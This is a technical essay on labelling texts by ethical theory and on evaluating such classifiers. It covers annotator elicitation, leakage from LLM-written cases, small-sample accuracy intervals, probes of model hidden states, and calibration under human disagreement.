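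A classifier can be highly accurate even when the labels it learns from are wrong. If developers apply the label "virtue ethics" to every text that mentions a principle, the classifier can learn to do the same almost perfectly. It can also learn cues unrelated to moral reasoning. The *Moral Compass* data came from 28 Reddit forums, and the researchers noticed that replies in legal, professional and other formal forums tended to favour duties, while those in everyday settings leaned towards consequentialism and virtue ethics. A program trained on such data might learn to treat legal vocabulary as a sign of deontology.

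Developers could test validity by changing only the reason in a text. One version of the nurse's note might read "I waited because the news would have caused a panic", and another "I waited because I had promised the consultant". The label should change from consequentialism to deontology. If they replace the hospital with a garage and keep the reason, the label should stay the same.

### One choice or every theory that applies

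The wording of the annotators' question also affects what the labels can show. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where each rater picks one option, with response-set elicitation, where each rater marks every option they consider reasonable. The paper is about language models that grade the output of other systems, but the comparison applies equally to ethical theories.

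Their model starts with $\theta$, the share of raters who would consistently endorse each possible set of options if they read carefully. With two theories, the sets are consequentialism only, deontology only, and both. A matrix $E$ describes mistakes by giving the probability that a rater who really endorses one set reports another. A second matrix, $F$, gives the probability that a rater who reports a set will choose each option in it when allowed only one. The forced-choice shares are then

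$$O=F(E\theta)$$

Suppose nobody makes mistakes, so that $E$ changes nothing, and that raters who see both theories pick one at random. With the sets in the order above, $F$ is

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose half the raters see only a consequentialist argument in one of the nurse's notes and half see only a deontological one, so $\theta=(0.5,0.5,0)$. In a second note, every rater sees both arguments, so $\theta=(0,0,1)$. Multiplying by $F$ gives 50% for each theory in both cases. The raters disagree about the first note and agree completely that the second contains two arguments, but the forced-choice labels are identical, and collecting more of these labels would not distinguish the two cases.

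| What the raters see | Forced choice: consequentialism, deontology | Marking all that apply: consequentialism, deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Half see only consequentialism, half see only deontology | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| All see both and pick at random | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| All see both, but 80% pick consequentialism | 80%, 20% | 100%, 100% |

The last row shows how raters' habits can be mistaken for views about the text, since raters may prefer the first option on the form or the theory they know best. Mistakes have a different effect. If 10% of the raters in the second case overlook the deontological argument and the others still pick at random, the forced-choice split becomes 55% to 45%.

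Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the sets of answers they find reasonable only if the form has an option for every combination. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" for raters who find both answers reasonable. Three theories would need seven options, or eight with "none of these", which amounts to asking for response sets. The model also assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and choose among reasonable options in the same way. This is doubtful for ethical theories, since a Kantian and a utilitarian who both see the same two arguments may favour different ones.

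Developers should keep the set of theories each rater marked as well as the total for each theory, because different sets can produce the same totals. If half the raters mark both consequentialism and deontology and the other half mark only virtue ethics, each theory's total is 50%. The totals are the same if half mark only consequentialism and the other half mark both deontology and virtue ethics.

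Guerdan and colleagues show why this matters in practice, using online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters had made forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who did not choose "toxic" would have accepted it as a reasonable answer. If the share was 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five language models at matching the raters' decisions about which comments to remove. If it was 30%, Claude matched only 55% of those decisions, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, yet the usual measure of agreement was still higher for Claude. Because the share is an assumption, the forced-choice data could not establish which model was better.

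Some disagreement comes from the question itself. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which have several reasonable interpretations, from vague ones, which don't show where to draw a line. It gives the example of asking whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may think of fans of the Green Bay Packers football team, and a Dutch person of a wartime slur. "Which theory fits this note?" is similarly ambiguous, because it could be about the nurse's motive, her stated defence or the best defence anyone could give. It is also vague about how much discussion of consequences makes a note consequentialist. Asking "Which of these theories does the writer rely on to defend the decision?" removes most of the ambiguity, and examples of borderline notes would reduce the vagueness.

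If each item has only one reference label, a classifier that finds a valid second argument is marked wrong. In a simulation for the 2024 paper, this scoring underestimated the system's performance, and the error grew with the share of items that had more than one valid answer.

### Experts, crowds and language models

Moral philosophers are the obvious choice of labellers because they know the difference between contractualism and contractarianism. For *MoReBench*, 53 experts, 64% of them with doctorates, wrote criteria for good reasoning about each scenario. The theory part of the benchmark has 30 scenarios for each of the five frameworks. The experts didn't have to recognise a theory in a text, because they were given a definition of the framework and wrote criteria for reasoning within it. A second expert then revised each set of criteria. This probably improved them, but it left one agreed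 set per scenario, so the data can't show how philosophers would divide over a case.

Experts also seem to agree well on narrow questions. When two of them independently judged whether a language model's answer met each criterion, their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.75 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). This gives some support for asking about one theory at a time, although it is easier to check, for example, whether an answer "identifies that Alex is the strongest climber" than whether an argument is Kantian.

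Crowdworkers are cheaper, but developers tend to give them a different task. For *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) had crowdworkers in Japan write and check about 78,000 examples in categories based on ethical theories. The utilitarianism question was which of two situations brings more well-being. The deontology questions were whether a duty suits a role and whether an excuse outweighs a request, and the virtue ethics question was whether a trait fits an action. Kappa was 0.61 and 0.78 for the two kinds of deontology question and 0.59 for virtue ethics, but only 0.18 for utilitarianism. Takeshita and Rzepka think kappa was low for utilitarianism because workers relied on their own ideas of well-being.

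None of these questions was about which theory someone is using, so the results don't show whether crowdworkers could answer that. They do suggest that label quality can vary greatly between theories, which an average over all of them would hide. Takeshita and Rzepka also discarded examples on which the workers were split. That makes sense for a test with one correct answer per item, but a theory distribution is meant for the cases this rule removes.

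Keeping the split cases requires many annotators. If the true share for a theory is 50%, an estimate from three annotators has a standard error of 29 percentage points. Getting within about 10 points 95% of the time takes roughly 100 annotators per case, or 45,000 completed forms for a benchmark of 450 cases. This workload helps explain why researchers turn to language models.

Aijaz and colleagues treated DeepSeek V3's scores for the three families as "true values". They chose the model for its agreement with human annotators but give no figure for that agreement. In *Moral Compass*, which tested five models on scoring features such as severity and intention, a different DeepSeek model, R1, had the largest average error. The human check there was more specific, as eight ethicists rated the output for 32 cases from 1 to 5, but the researchers say only that the experts' opinions aligned "relatively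 well" with the model's responses.

DeepSeek also wrote some of the cases in the 2026 benchmark. The researchers took real cases from the *Moral Compass* data and inferred their subtheories with an expert's help, but they could not find 30 examples for some subtheories. To reach 30, they gave DeepSeek an explanation of the subtheory, a template and known examples, and asked it for more. Because DeepSeek wrote these cases to fit a label, they are likely to be unusually clear examples of their subtheories. DeepSeek then scored them too, and a model may more easily identify a subtheory such as Stoic ethics in text it generated itself. The classifier trained on this benchmark could inherit both effects.

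Even a published agreement figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, divide exactly 100 points among the five *MoReBench* frameworks for each of 14,384 steps of reasoning. Three research assistants with some training in ethics did the same for a sample. The average cosine similarity between their points and the model's was 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. An annotator who gave every framework 20 points without reading the text could get a similar score. For one step in the paper, the model awarded 35, 20, 25, 10 and 10 points, and this annotator would score 0.90 against it. Against a hypothetical, more uneven split of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, the score would be 0.82.

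The instructions may also have flattened the splits. After a pilot, Huang and colleagues told the annotators to consider all five frameworks before scoring and warned them against all-or-nothing answers when several were partly present. This sensible advice makes it harder to tell how much of the spread comes from the texts. Annotators also don't always follow instructions. Only 23 of 90 ratings of the reasoning's coherence fell within the range that the printed guidelines prescribed.

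A language model can still save people most of the labelling work if they check its labels properly. Several philosophers could independently mark every theory that applies in a random sample of cases. The researchers could then analyse the real cases separately from those that DeepSeek wrote, and publish the model's agreement with the philosophers for each theory. For comparison, they could include the philosophers' agreement with each other and the score of an annotator who gives every case the same answer.

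## Training the classifier and reading its accuracy

Aijaz and colleagues trained a classifier on their 450 cases to choose among all fifteen subtheories. Each case is labelled with one subtheory, and accuracy is the share of test cases in which the classifier's most probable subtheory matches the label. Accuracy does not measure the rest of the distribution. If the label for the nurse's case is act utilitarianism, a classifier is correct whether it gives act utilitarianism a probability of 0.95 or only 0.3, with Kantian deontology next at 0.25.

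### From a case to a subtheory

The first inputs are the three family scores that DeepSeek V3 assigned to the case. Aijaz and colleagues call these scores "true values", but the classifier uses them as inputs to predict the subtheory. If the nurse's scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the program adds the name of the leading family, the margin between the top two scores (0.2), their ratio (1.67), and the entropy of all three. These additions contain no new information about the case, but they can make patterns in the scores easier for the classifier to use.

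Next, three sentence encoders turn the text into vectors. MiniLM produces 384 numbers, and two larger encoders, based on RoBERTa and MPNet, produce 768 each. Joined end to end, these make a vector of 1,920 numbers. The RoBERTa encoder accepts only short inputs, so it gets a summary of the case. The MPNet encoder was trained on 215 million pairs of questions and answers. Such training only teaches an encoder to place a question close to its answer, although Aijaz and colleagues think it adds a layer of reasoning.

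The last group of inputs describes the context: how severe, lasting and beneficial the consequences are, whether the agent's intention was good, and which principles the act upholds or violates. Each possible value gets its own column, which contains 1 if the value applies and 0 if it doesn't.

Three programs then make separate predictions from all these inputs. Two, a random forest and XGBoost, use decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the cases and combines their predictions. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The third program, a linear support vector machine, fits flat boundaries that separate the subtheories by as wide a margin as possible. A second XGBoost model then combines the three sets of predictions into a final one, a method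 called stacking.

Training the support vector machine penalises large weights, which reduces overfitting (learning accidental features of the training cases) but can't rule it out, although Aijaz and colleagues describe the machine as immune to it. With 1,920 numbers per case and only 450 cases, a flat boundary can almost always separate the classes perfectly, even with randomly shuffled labels. Success on the training cases is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about ethics. In stacking, the second XGBoost model will rely too heavily on the other programs' predictions if it learns from predictions they made about their own training cases.

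### Eighty correct answers out of ninety

The full system was 88.89% accurate, compared with 6.67% for random guessing among fifteen subtheories. Aijaz and colleagues also ran ablations, retraining the system without some of its inputs.

The test set most likely had 90 cases, a fifth of the benchmark, with six cases per subtheory if the split was even. All seven accuracies in the paper, including those for versions with one encoder missing, are multiples of 1/90. For example, 88.89% is 80/90 and 85.56% is 77/90. If the researchers had tested the system on all 450 cases in turn, the accuracies would be multiples of 1/450, and only one in five possible results would also be a multiple of 1/90. Seven independent results would all be multiples of 1/90 by chance only about once in 78,000 times.

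The counts and intervals below depend on that inference.

| Inputs | Reported accuracy | Correct out of 90 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, context and theory scores | 88.89% | 80 | 81–94% |
| Text and context | 85.56% | 77 | 77–91% |
| Text and theory scores | 81.11% | 73 | 72–88% |
| Text only | 77.78% | 70 | 68–85% |

The intervals use a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ cases, with $z=1.96$, the limits are

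$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method or a Bayesian one for small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals, which assume errors follow a bell curve, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper also advises against pooling different tasks to make a test look larger. If the system got five of the six Stoic cases right, for example, the interval for Stoic ethics alone would run from 44% to 97%.

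Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the theory scores and the context features both contribute meaningful structure. In their table, adding the theory scores yields three more correct answers and adding the context features yields seven, whether or not the system already has the other. Every version was presumably tested on the same 90 cases, so two versions should be compared only on the cases that one got right and the other got wrong. If the versions are equally good, each of these cases is like a coin toss. At best, the theory scores corrected three answers and spoiled none, but three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. If they corrected five and spoiled two, the evidence is even weaker.

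The seven extra correct answers from the context features are more convincing, but only if the two versions disagreed on few cases. If the features corrected eight answers and spoiled one, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance 4% of the time. If they corrected nine and spoiled two, the figure would be 6.5%. The full system's ten-answer lead over the text-only version would be fairly strong evidence even if the two disagreed on as many as twenty cases. Some of the added inputs therefore probably help, but the experiment can't show that the theory scores do. It provides even less evidence about the encoders, since leaving one out reduced the number of correct answers by only one or two.

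The 88.89% may also be slightly too high because Aijaz and colleagues chose their design after much experimentation. Suppose they had tried ten designs, each with a true accuracy of 85%. If the designs made unrelated errors, the best of them would score about 90% on 90 cases by luck. Real designs share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but it disappears only if the test cases are not used to choose the design.

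### Inputs that give away the label

Leakage occurs when a classifier's input contains information about the answer that wouldn't be available for a new case. The theory scores are an obvious possible source, because DeepSeek produced them and also wrote some of the cases to fit a named subtheory. If DeepSeek saw only the text when it scored a case, the scores are legitimate inputs, since a hospital could obtain them for a new note in the same way. If its instructions also included the subtheory, which is one of the benchmark's columns, the scores leak the label.

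Even then, the damage would probably be modest. The scores cover only the three families, and a classifier that knew the family but guessed among its five subtheories would be right 20% of the time. Removing them also reduced the number of correct answers by only three.

The context features account for more of the accuracy, and some of them could come much closer to naming the subtheory. In the Moral Compass data, from which the real cases come, a language model used fewer than five words to describe the principles that an act upheld or violated. For a divine command case it might write "obedience to God", which is nearly the label itself. Such a phrase is a useful summary if the model wrote it after reading only the case. But DeepSeek may have filled in the principles for the cases it wrote while the prompt still named the subtheory. The researchers could check this by extracting the features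 again with a different model that sees only the text.

The classifier could also benefit from similarities between the written cases, because DeepSeek received known examples of a subtheory when it wrote new ones. If an example is in the training set and its imitation is in the test set, the classifier can succeed by recognising the story. Developers can prevent this by keeping each example and all its imitations in the same set.

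Even without copying, cases written by a language model may be easier than real ones. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo create new versions of two reading tests, one on negation and one on quantities. After much work on the prompts, 72.8% of the negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions followed the original guidelines. Researchers who compared GPT-4 Turbo's edited passages with human ones generally preferred GPT-4 Turbo's, but language models scored lower on the human versions of the tests. The models also ranked differently on the two versions.

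Classifying ethical theories is a different task, but the cases DeepSeek wrote could also be easier to classify. If 30 of the 90 test cases came from DeepSeek and the classifier got all of them right, it would have got 50 of the 60 real cases right, or 83%. If 45 came from DeepSeek and it got all of those right, its accuracy on the real cases would be 78%.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a problem similar to having DeepSeek score its own cases. When one language model generates training data and another grades the system trained on it, the grades are inflated if the two models are related. Using a scorer from a different developer would remove this relationship.

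### Perfect accuracy on the three families

Results in a project report from the same institute raise doubts about how ambiguous the cases are. In *Embedding morality in AI systems*, Goel (2025) used 450 scenarios, fifteen theories and language-model scores for the three families. Goel also co-authored the 2026 paper, so the data appear to be the same or an earlier version. The best classifier was logistic regression, a much simpler method that computes one weighted sum per class. It identified the exact theory in 67 of 90 cases (74.44%) and the family in all of them.

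In all 23 mistakes, the classifier chose another subtheory from the correct family. This may explain why the theory scores helped so little, since scores for the families add little when the text already identifies the family. With text alone, the elaborate 2026 system got only three more answers right than logistic regression did, if the tests are comparable.

The classifier's perfect accuracy suggests that the benchmark contains few cases in which the choice of family is in doubt. If five of the 90 test cases had been toss-ups between two families, with the reference label picked at random, the classifier would have had a one in 32 chance of getting all five right. With ten toss-ups, the chance would have been about one in a thousand. Goel says the scenarios were designed to elicit responses corresponding to each theory, and cases written for that purpose should be easy to sort.

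The cases may still contain overlap that the labels don't show, if the labellers always chose the same family for notes that fit two. The classifier may also rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a phrase that DeepSeek repeats in every virtue ethics case. Either way, the family label is easy to predict, so difficulty in predicting it can't explain a spread-out distribution over families.

The family scores may preserve some of the overlap. When Goel used linear regression to predict them from the text, the predictions accounted for 58% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.58). The other 42% could include both real differences in how strongly cases draw on each theory and inconsistency in the language model's scoring. Scoring each case several times would give an estimate of that inconsistency. A better test of the classifier itself would use notes that independent labellers split between families,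 and check whether the classifier spreads its probability over the same families.

### From philosophy papers to court opinions

High accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. The clearest example is an earlier classifier, described in *Automated Classification of Modes of Moral Reasoning in Judicial Decisions* (Mainali, Meier and colleagues, 2020). Its developers believed it was the first to sort moral reasoning into the usual theories of ethics. They wanted to know whether American judges reason from consequences or from duties. They had no labelled court opinions, so they trained a linear support vector machine on applied ethics papers that an online archive had already tagged by theory.

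Mainali and colleagues took 14 consequentialist and 11 deontological papers from the archive. To get more examples, they cut each group into 100 equal chunks. They then counted words and phrases of up to three words, giving more weight to those distinctive of a chunk. They also trained an "other" class on different philosophy papers, so that the program didn't have to label every text as consequentialist or deontological. The program classified over 90% of the held-out chunks correctly.

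That accuracy is hard to trust, because the program could have succeeded by recognising an author's style or topic. There were about seven chunks per consequentialist paper and nine per deontological one, so almost any chunk in the test set would have had others from the same paper in the training set. Mainali and colleagues repeated the random split several times, but every such split mixes chunks of the same papers. To avoid this, they would have needed to hold out whole papers for testing.

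They did see signs of the problem when accuracy on held-out chunks approached 100% very quickly, so they examined the 50 strongest predictors for each theory. These included "fetus", which was common because many of the papers were about medical ethics, and words from the watermark that the university's licence added to the files. They deleted such terms by hand. This works for terms that look absurd, but a word that seems to belong to a theory can be just as misleading.

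Mainali and colleagues then applied the classifier to opinions of the US federal appeals courts from 1883 to 2013. The passages it rated most deontological all contain the word "duty". One compares customs duties on imports, and another explains how an insurer's duty to defend a client differs from its duty to pay. The passages it rated most consequentialist concern the rules of bankruptcy procedure, the meaning of "code" in a patent, and the job codes in a dispute over layoffs. The researchers regard one sentence, about considering each bankruptcy rule together with every other rule, as a clear example of consequentialist reasoning, but it is about how to interpret rules and doesn't mention any consequences.

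These errors undermine the main finding that consequentialist reasoning increased over time and jumped in the 1930s. Mainali and colleagues suggest that the Depression or a new school of legal thought may have changed how judges reasoned. They also acknowledge that "code" and "rule" may simply have become more common as courts decided more cases under statutes. The rankings by topic fit this second explanation. The classifier labelled 93.9% of opinions on technology law consequentialist, compared with 44.7% of those on wills and trusts. It also ranked Neil Gorsuch, who is known for deciding cases by the text of a statute, as the most consequentialist judge.

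A classifier trained elsewhere could have the same trouble in a hospital, where a nurse may write that the "duty doctor" was busy or that she followed the "code of conduct". Aijaz and colleagues' system uses sentence encoders, which take account of context, so a single word should mislead it less easily. But its training and test cases come from the same mixture of Reddit posts and DeepSeek's writing, so its test accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would classify hospital notes. Developers would have to label a sample of those notes and test the classifier on it.

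### Training on a split

Huang and colleagues use the whole distribution as the training target. They had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps each, and used GPT-OSS-120B's split of 100 points among ethical theories for each step. For Llama and Qwen, whose internal workings can be inspected, they also recorded the hidden state at the end of each step, a list of 8,192 numbers at each of the model's 81 layers. They then trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the split of points from these numbers.

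The probe uses the same weighted sums and softmax as an ordinary text classifier. Training makes its output $\hat y$ as close as possible to the target split $y$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D(y\|\hat y)=\sum_k y_k\ln\frac{y_k}{\hat y_k}$$

KL is zero if the two distributions are identical and rises as they diverge. If the target for the nurse is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an output of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a KL of 0.03, and one of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a KL of 0.52. Both outputs give consequentialism the highest probability, so they would score the same on accuracy.

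Huang and colleagues trained on 350 scenarios per model, then used another 75 to choose settings and 75 to test. The table compares four ways of predicting the split, and lower figures are better.

| Prediction | KL for Llama | KL for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points for every framework | 0.199 | 0.189 |
| Probe trained on the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| The usual split for that step, whatever the text | 0.159 | 0.165 |
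| Probe trained on the same model | 0.123 | 0.137 |

The probes clearly learned something about the individual texts, because they beat the usual split for each step. These figures are from the best of 81 layers, which could exaggerate the result, but 26 of Llama's layers came within 0.005 of the best. The improvement is limited, however. Llama's probe removes 38% of the error of an even split, and predicting the usual split for each of the four steps would achieve just over half of that reduction. Averaged over the steps, the probes rank the scorer's leading framework first a little over half the time.

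A probe trained on one model was less accurate when tested on the other than under the usual split, so it hadn't learned a general way to recognise ethical frameworks. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, found that probes can also fail to transfer within a single model. They trained probes on six language models to answer questions from five parts of an ethics benchmark, such as whether an excuse is reasonable or whether a character trait fits a description. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes tested on the same part they were trained on reached 95% accuracy for virtue but only 84% for utilitarianism. The probe trained on commonsense morality was close to chance on questions about justice.

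The probes' confidence stayed high even when they failed in this way. Xu and colleagues later found that the probes partly relied on surface features of the benchmark's templates. The probes assess answers within a framework and don't identify which framework a text uses, but a theory classifier could have the same weakness.

### What the 100 points measure

Even a probe that matched its target perfectly would only reproduce the judgements of GPT-OSS-120B. Huang and colleagues report that the entropy of the points was 93 to 94% of its maximum and take this as a sign of genuine engagement with several frameworks. High entropy can't establish that, because a scorer that spread its points almost evenly without reading the text would also produce it.

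To get this figure, the researchers also averaged the points over four steps before calculating the entropy. Suppose a model uses only duties in its first step, only consequences in the second, only virtues in the third and only contractualist principles in the fourth. Each step has an entropy of zero, but the average gives four frameworks 25 points each, and the entropy of that average is 86% of the maximum.

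The average entropy of individual steps can be estimated from the KL table, because the KL divergence for an even prediction over five frameworks is $\ln 5$ minus the entropy of the target. Llama's figure of 0.199 therefore implies an average entropy of 1.609 − 0.199 = 1.41 nats per step, or about 88% of the maximum. Qwen's figure implies nearly the same. Individual steps are somewhat less mixed than the reported entropy suggests, but still very mixed. The leading framework typically got 35 points, and it got more than 50 in only 8.1% of steps.

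In another experiment, Huang and colleagues told the models to use a single framework throughout. On average, the scorer gave that framework 76.5 points when it was utilitarianism, 60.5 when it was deontology and 49.2 when it was contractualism. The models may have brought in other considerations anyway, or the scorer may find several frameworks in almost any moral argument. Either way, 60 points for deontology may be about as many as a thoroughly deontological text can get. If the scorer spread the remaining points evenly over the other frameworks, the text's scores would have 76% of the maximum entropy.

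Requiring the points to add up to 100 also hides part of the spread. In a check with a slightly different list of frameworks, the average scores for GPT-5's third step were 76 for consequentialism, 68 for deontology, 59 for virtue ethics, 52 for care ethics and 51 for social contract theory, a total of about 306. Dividing by that total turns 76 into 25%, which looks weak. The scores for Llama's second step added up to only 227. Rescaling both steps to 100 hides the fact that the scorer found more moral argument of every kind in GPT-5's step.

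Human annotators offer the only outside check on the points, and their average cosine similarity of 0.859 makes it a weak one, because someone who gives every framework 20 points without reading can match it. For a step in the paper with a split of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, that person would score

$$\frac{20(30+25+20+15+10)}{\sqrt{5\times20^2}\,\sqrt{30^2+25^2+20^2+15^2+10^2}}=0.94$$

Even an annotator who exactly reversed the order, giving 10 points to the leading framework and 30 to the last, would score 0.78. Cosine similarity is high here mainly because all the figures are positive and fairly close together. Subtracting 20 from every figure before the comparison would solve this. The reversed order would then score −1, and the even split would become all zeros, for which cosine similarity is undefined.

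## Checking calibration and what the spread shows

Developers usually use expected calibration error to check whether a probability of 0.9 deserves more trust than one of 0.6, because accuracy doesn't measure this. The check makes sense if they read the probabilities as chances of matching a reference label, but not if they read them as forecasts of the share of annotators who will choose each label. Even a classifier with a low calibration error may spread its probabilities widely for reasons unrelated to moral difficulty.

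### Expected calibration error

To calculate the error, developers sort the test cases into bins by top-1 confidence, the largest probability in each distribution. They compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of cases. Suppose a classifier labels ten nurses' notes. On four of them its average confidence is 0.9, and it gets three right, so the gap is 0.15. On the other six its average confidence is 0.6, and it gets three right, so the gap is 0.10. The error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12.

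Small tests inflate the measured calibration error, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time in every bin. On 90 cases split into five equal bins, its measured calibration error would average about 0.09. With fifteen bins, a common choice, it would average about 0.15.

### A perfect forecast that fails the test

Measuring calibration runs into a more basic problem when annotators disagree. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's creators chose sentence pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

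The researchers imagined an "oracle" that returns the exact share of annotators behind each label. Its top label is always the majority's choice, so it is 100% accurate. But the majority's average share was only about 75%, so the oracle's average confidence was also about 75% and its calibration error was 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, was 74% accurate and had an error of 0.14, so by this measure it was better calibrated than the oracle, even though the oracle matches the human split exactly.

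Theory labels would have the same problem. If annotators split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the nurse's case, a classifier that returned exactly those shares would appear underconfident by 50 points.

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the output $f(x)$ with the annotators' shares $\bar\pi(x)$ separately for each text. They propose three measures. The entropy error is the difference in spread:

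$$\text{EntCE}(x)=H(f(x))-H(\bar\pi(x))$$

The ranking score is the proportion of texts for which the classifier puts all the labels in the same order as the annotators do. The distribution error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

$$\text{DistCE}(x)=\frac12\sum_k\left|f_k(x)-\bar\pi_k(x)\right|$$

The following outputs are for a case that annotators split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

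| Classifier's output | Entropy error | Same order as annotators | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | −0.64 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | No | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0 | No | 0.3 |

The last output has exactly the right amount of spread but the wrong leading theory. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) warns of the same error with yes-or-no labels, where shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance but opposite majorities. Developers who check only whether high entropy goes with high disagreement would miss the error.

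RoBERTa's average distribution error was 0.26. To find out how good a realistic forecast could be, Baan and colleagues drew a sample of 20 of the 100 votes for each text and used the vote shares in that sample as the prediction. RoBERTa made large errors far more often than these samples did. The comparison slightly favours the samples, because their votes are among the 100 being predicted, but the difference is much too large for this overlap to explain.

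The number of annotators limits how low the distribution error can go. For a true split of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares among five random annotators are off by about 0.25 on average, which is close to RoBERTa's error. The average falls to about 0.12 with 20 annotators and 0.05 with 100. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on cyberbullying severity, acknowledges this limit for its five labels per comment. Even a model that perfectly predicted the split across the whole pool of annotators could not exactly match the split among those five labels. Developers with so few labels should therefore compare a classifier's error with that of a perfect forecast rather than with zero.

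### What one temperature can repair

The standard remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling. The program divides every score by the same number, $T$, before it applies softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and a temperature below 1 sharpens it. Neither changes the order of the labels or the accuracy. Developers normally set aside some labelled cases and choose the temperature that makes the reference labels for those cases most probable.

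When Baan and colleagues did this for RoBERTa, its calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human distributions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made very large errors on fewer texts, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer texts.

A single temperature can't do much better when the classifier ranks the labels in the wrong order, as it did for 38% of the texts. If annotators divide 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the classifier returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.3. Flattening the output to an even split reduces the distance to 0.17, the lowest any temperature can reach, but only by discarding the classifier's prediction.

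Fitting the temperature to majority labels can also make a model overconfident about contested cases. If 70% of annotators pick consequentialism for one kind of case, the majority label is always consequentialism, so a probability near 1 fits best and these cases pull the temperature down. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, prove a version of this result under simplifying assumptions and illustrate it with artificial data. Two of their three groups of points have an undisputed label, and annotators split 70 to 30 over the third. The temperature that best fit the majority labels, 0.62, reduced the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

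The effect is also large on real texts. When Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to majority labels on ChaosNLI, a larger version of RoBERTa had an error of 10.55% against randomly chosen annotators. Fitting the temperature to the share of annotators who chose each label reduced the error to 3.22%. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels were no better, so the problem came from the labels rather than from the simplicity of the method.

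Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found a gap in the same direction in all nine combinations of model and dataset that he tested. The average gap, measured in squared error against the human shares, was 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. Some of the gap probably arose because Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary validation data and the other to texts from the contested dataset itself, which were more similar to the texts being tested. Tao and colleagues avoided this by fitting both temperatures to the same texts.

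In Tao and colleagues' experiments, one label per case from a randomly chosen annotator worked about as well as the full shares for fitting the better temperature, because the errors average out over many cases. Developers therefore don't need 100 annotators per case. Those who already have several labels per case can fit the temperature to those labels instead of to the majority's choice. But the ChaosNLI experiment used about 1,500 texts to fit this one number, so a temperature fitted to a few dozen moral cases would be much less certain. The random labels also have to come from the population whose disagreement the developers want to predict.

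### Lowering the temperature of a theory classifier

Aijaz and colleagues used temperature scaling for a different purpose, to reduce the high entropy of their classifier's outputs. With $T=0.6$, the entropy fell by 63%, from 1.66 to 0.61. This is a reduction to a little over a third of the original value, though they describe it as a reduction by a third. Both entropy values must refer to the fifteen subtheories, since the entropy of a distribution over three families can't exceed 1.10 nats.

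If the figures are in nats, 1.66 is the entropy of an even split among about five subtheories, and 0.61 is that of an even split among fewer than two. The cases and the classifier's weights were the same before and after. Applied to the nurse's case, the same temperature gives:

$$(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)\ \longrightarrow\ (0.61,\ 0.26,\ 0.13)$$

Sharpening the output lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.92 nats and raises the margin from 0.20 to 0.35, without adding any information about the nurse. A hospital that refers cases to a person when the entropy exceeds 1 nat would refer this case under the original output but not under the sharpened one.

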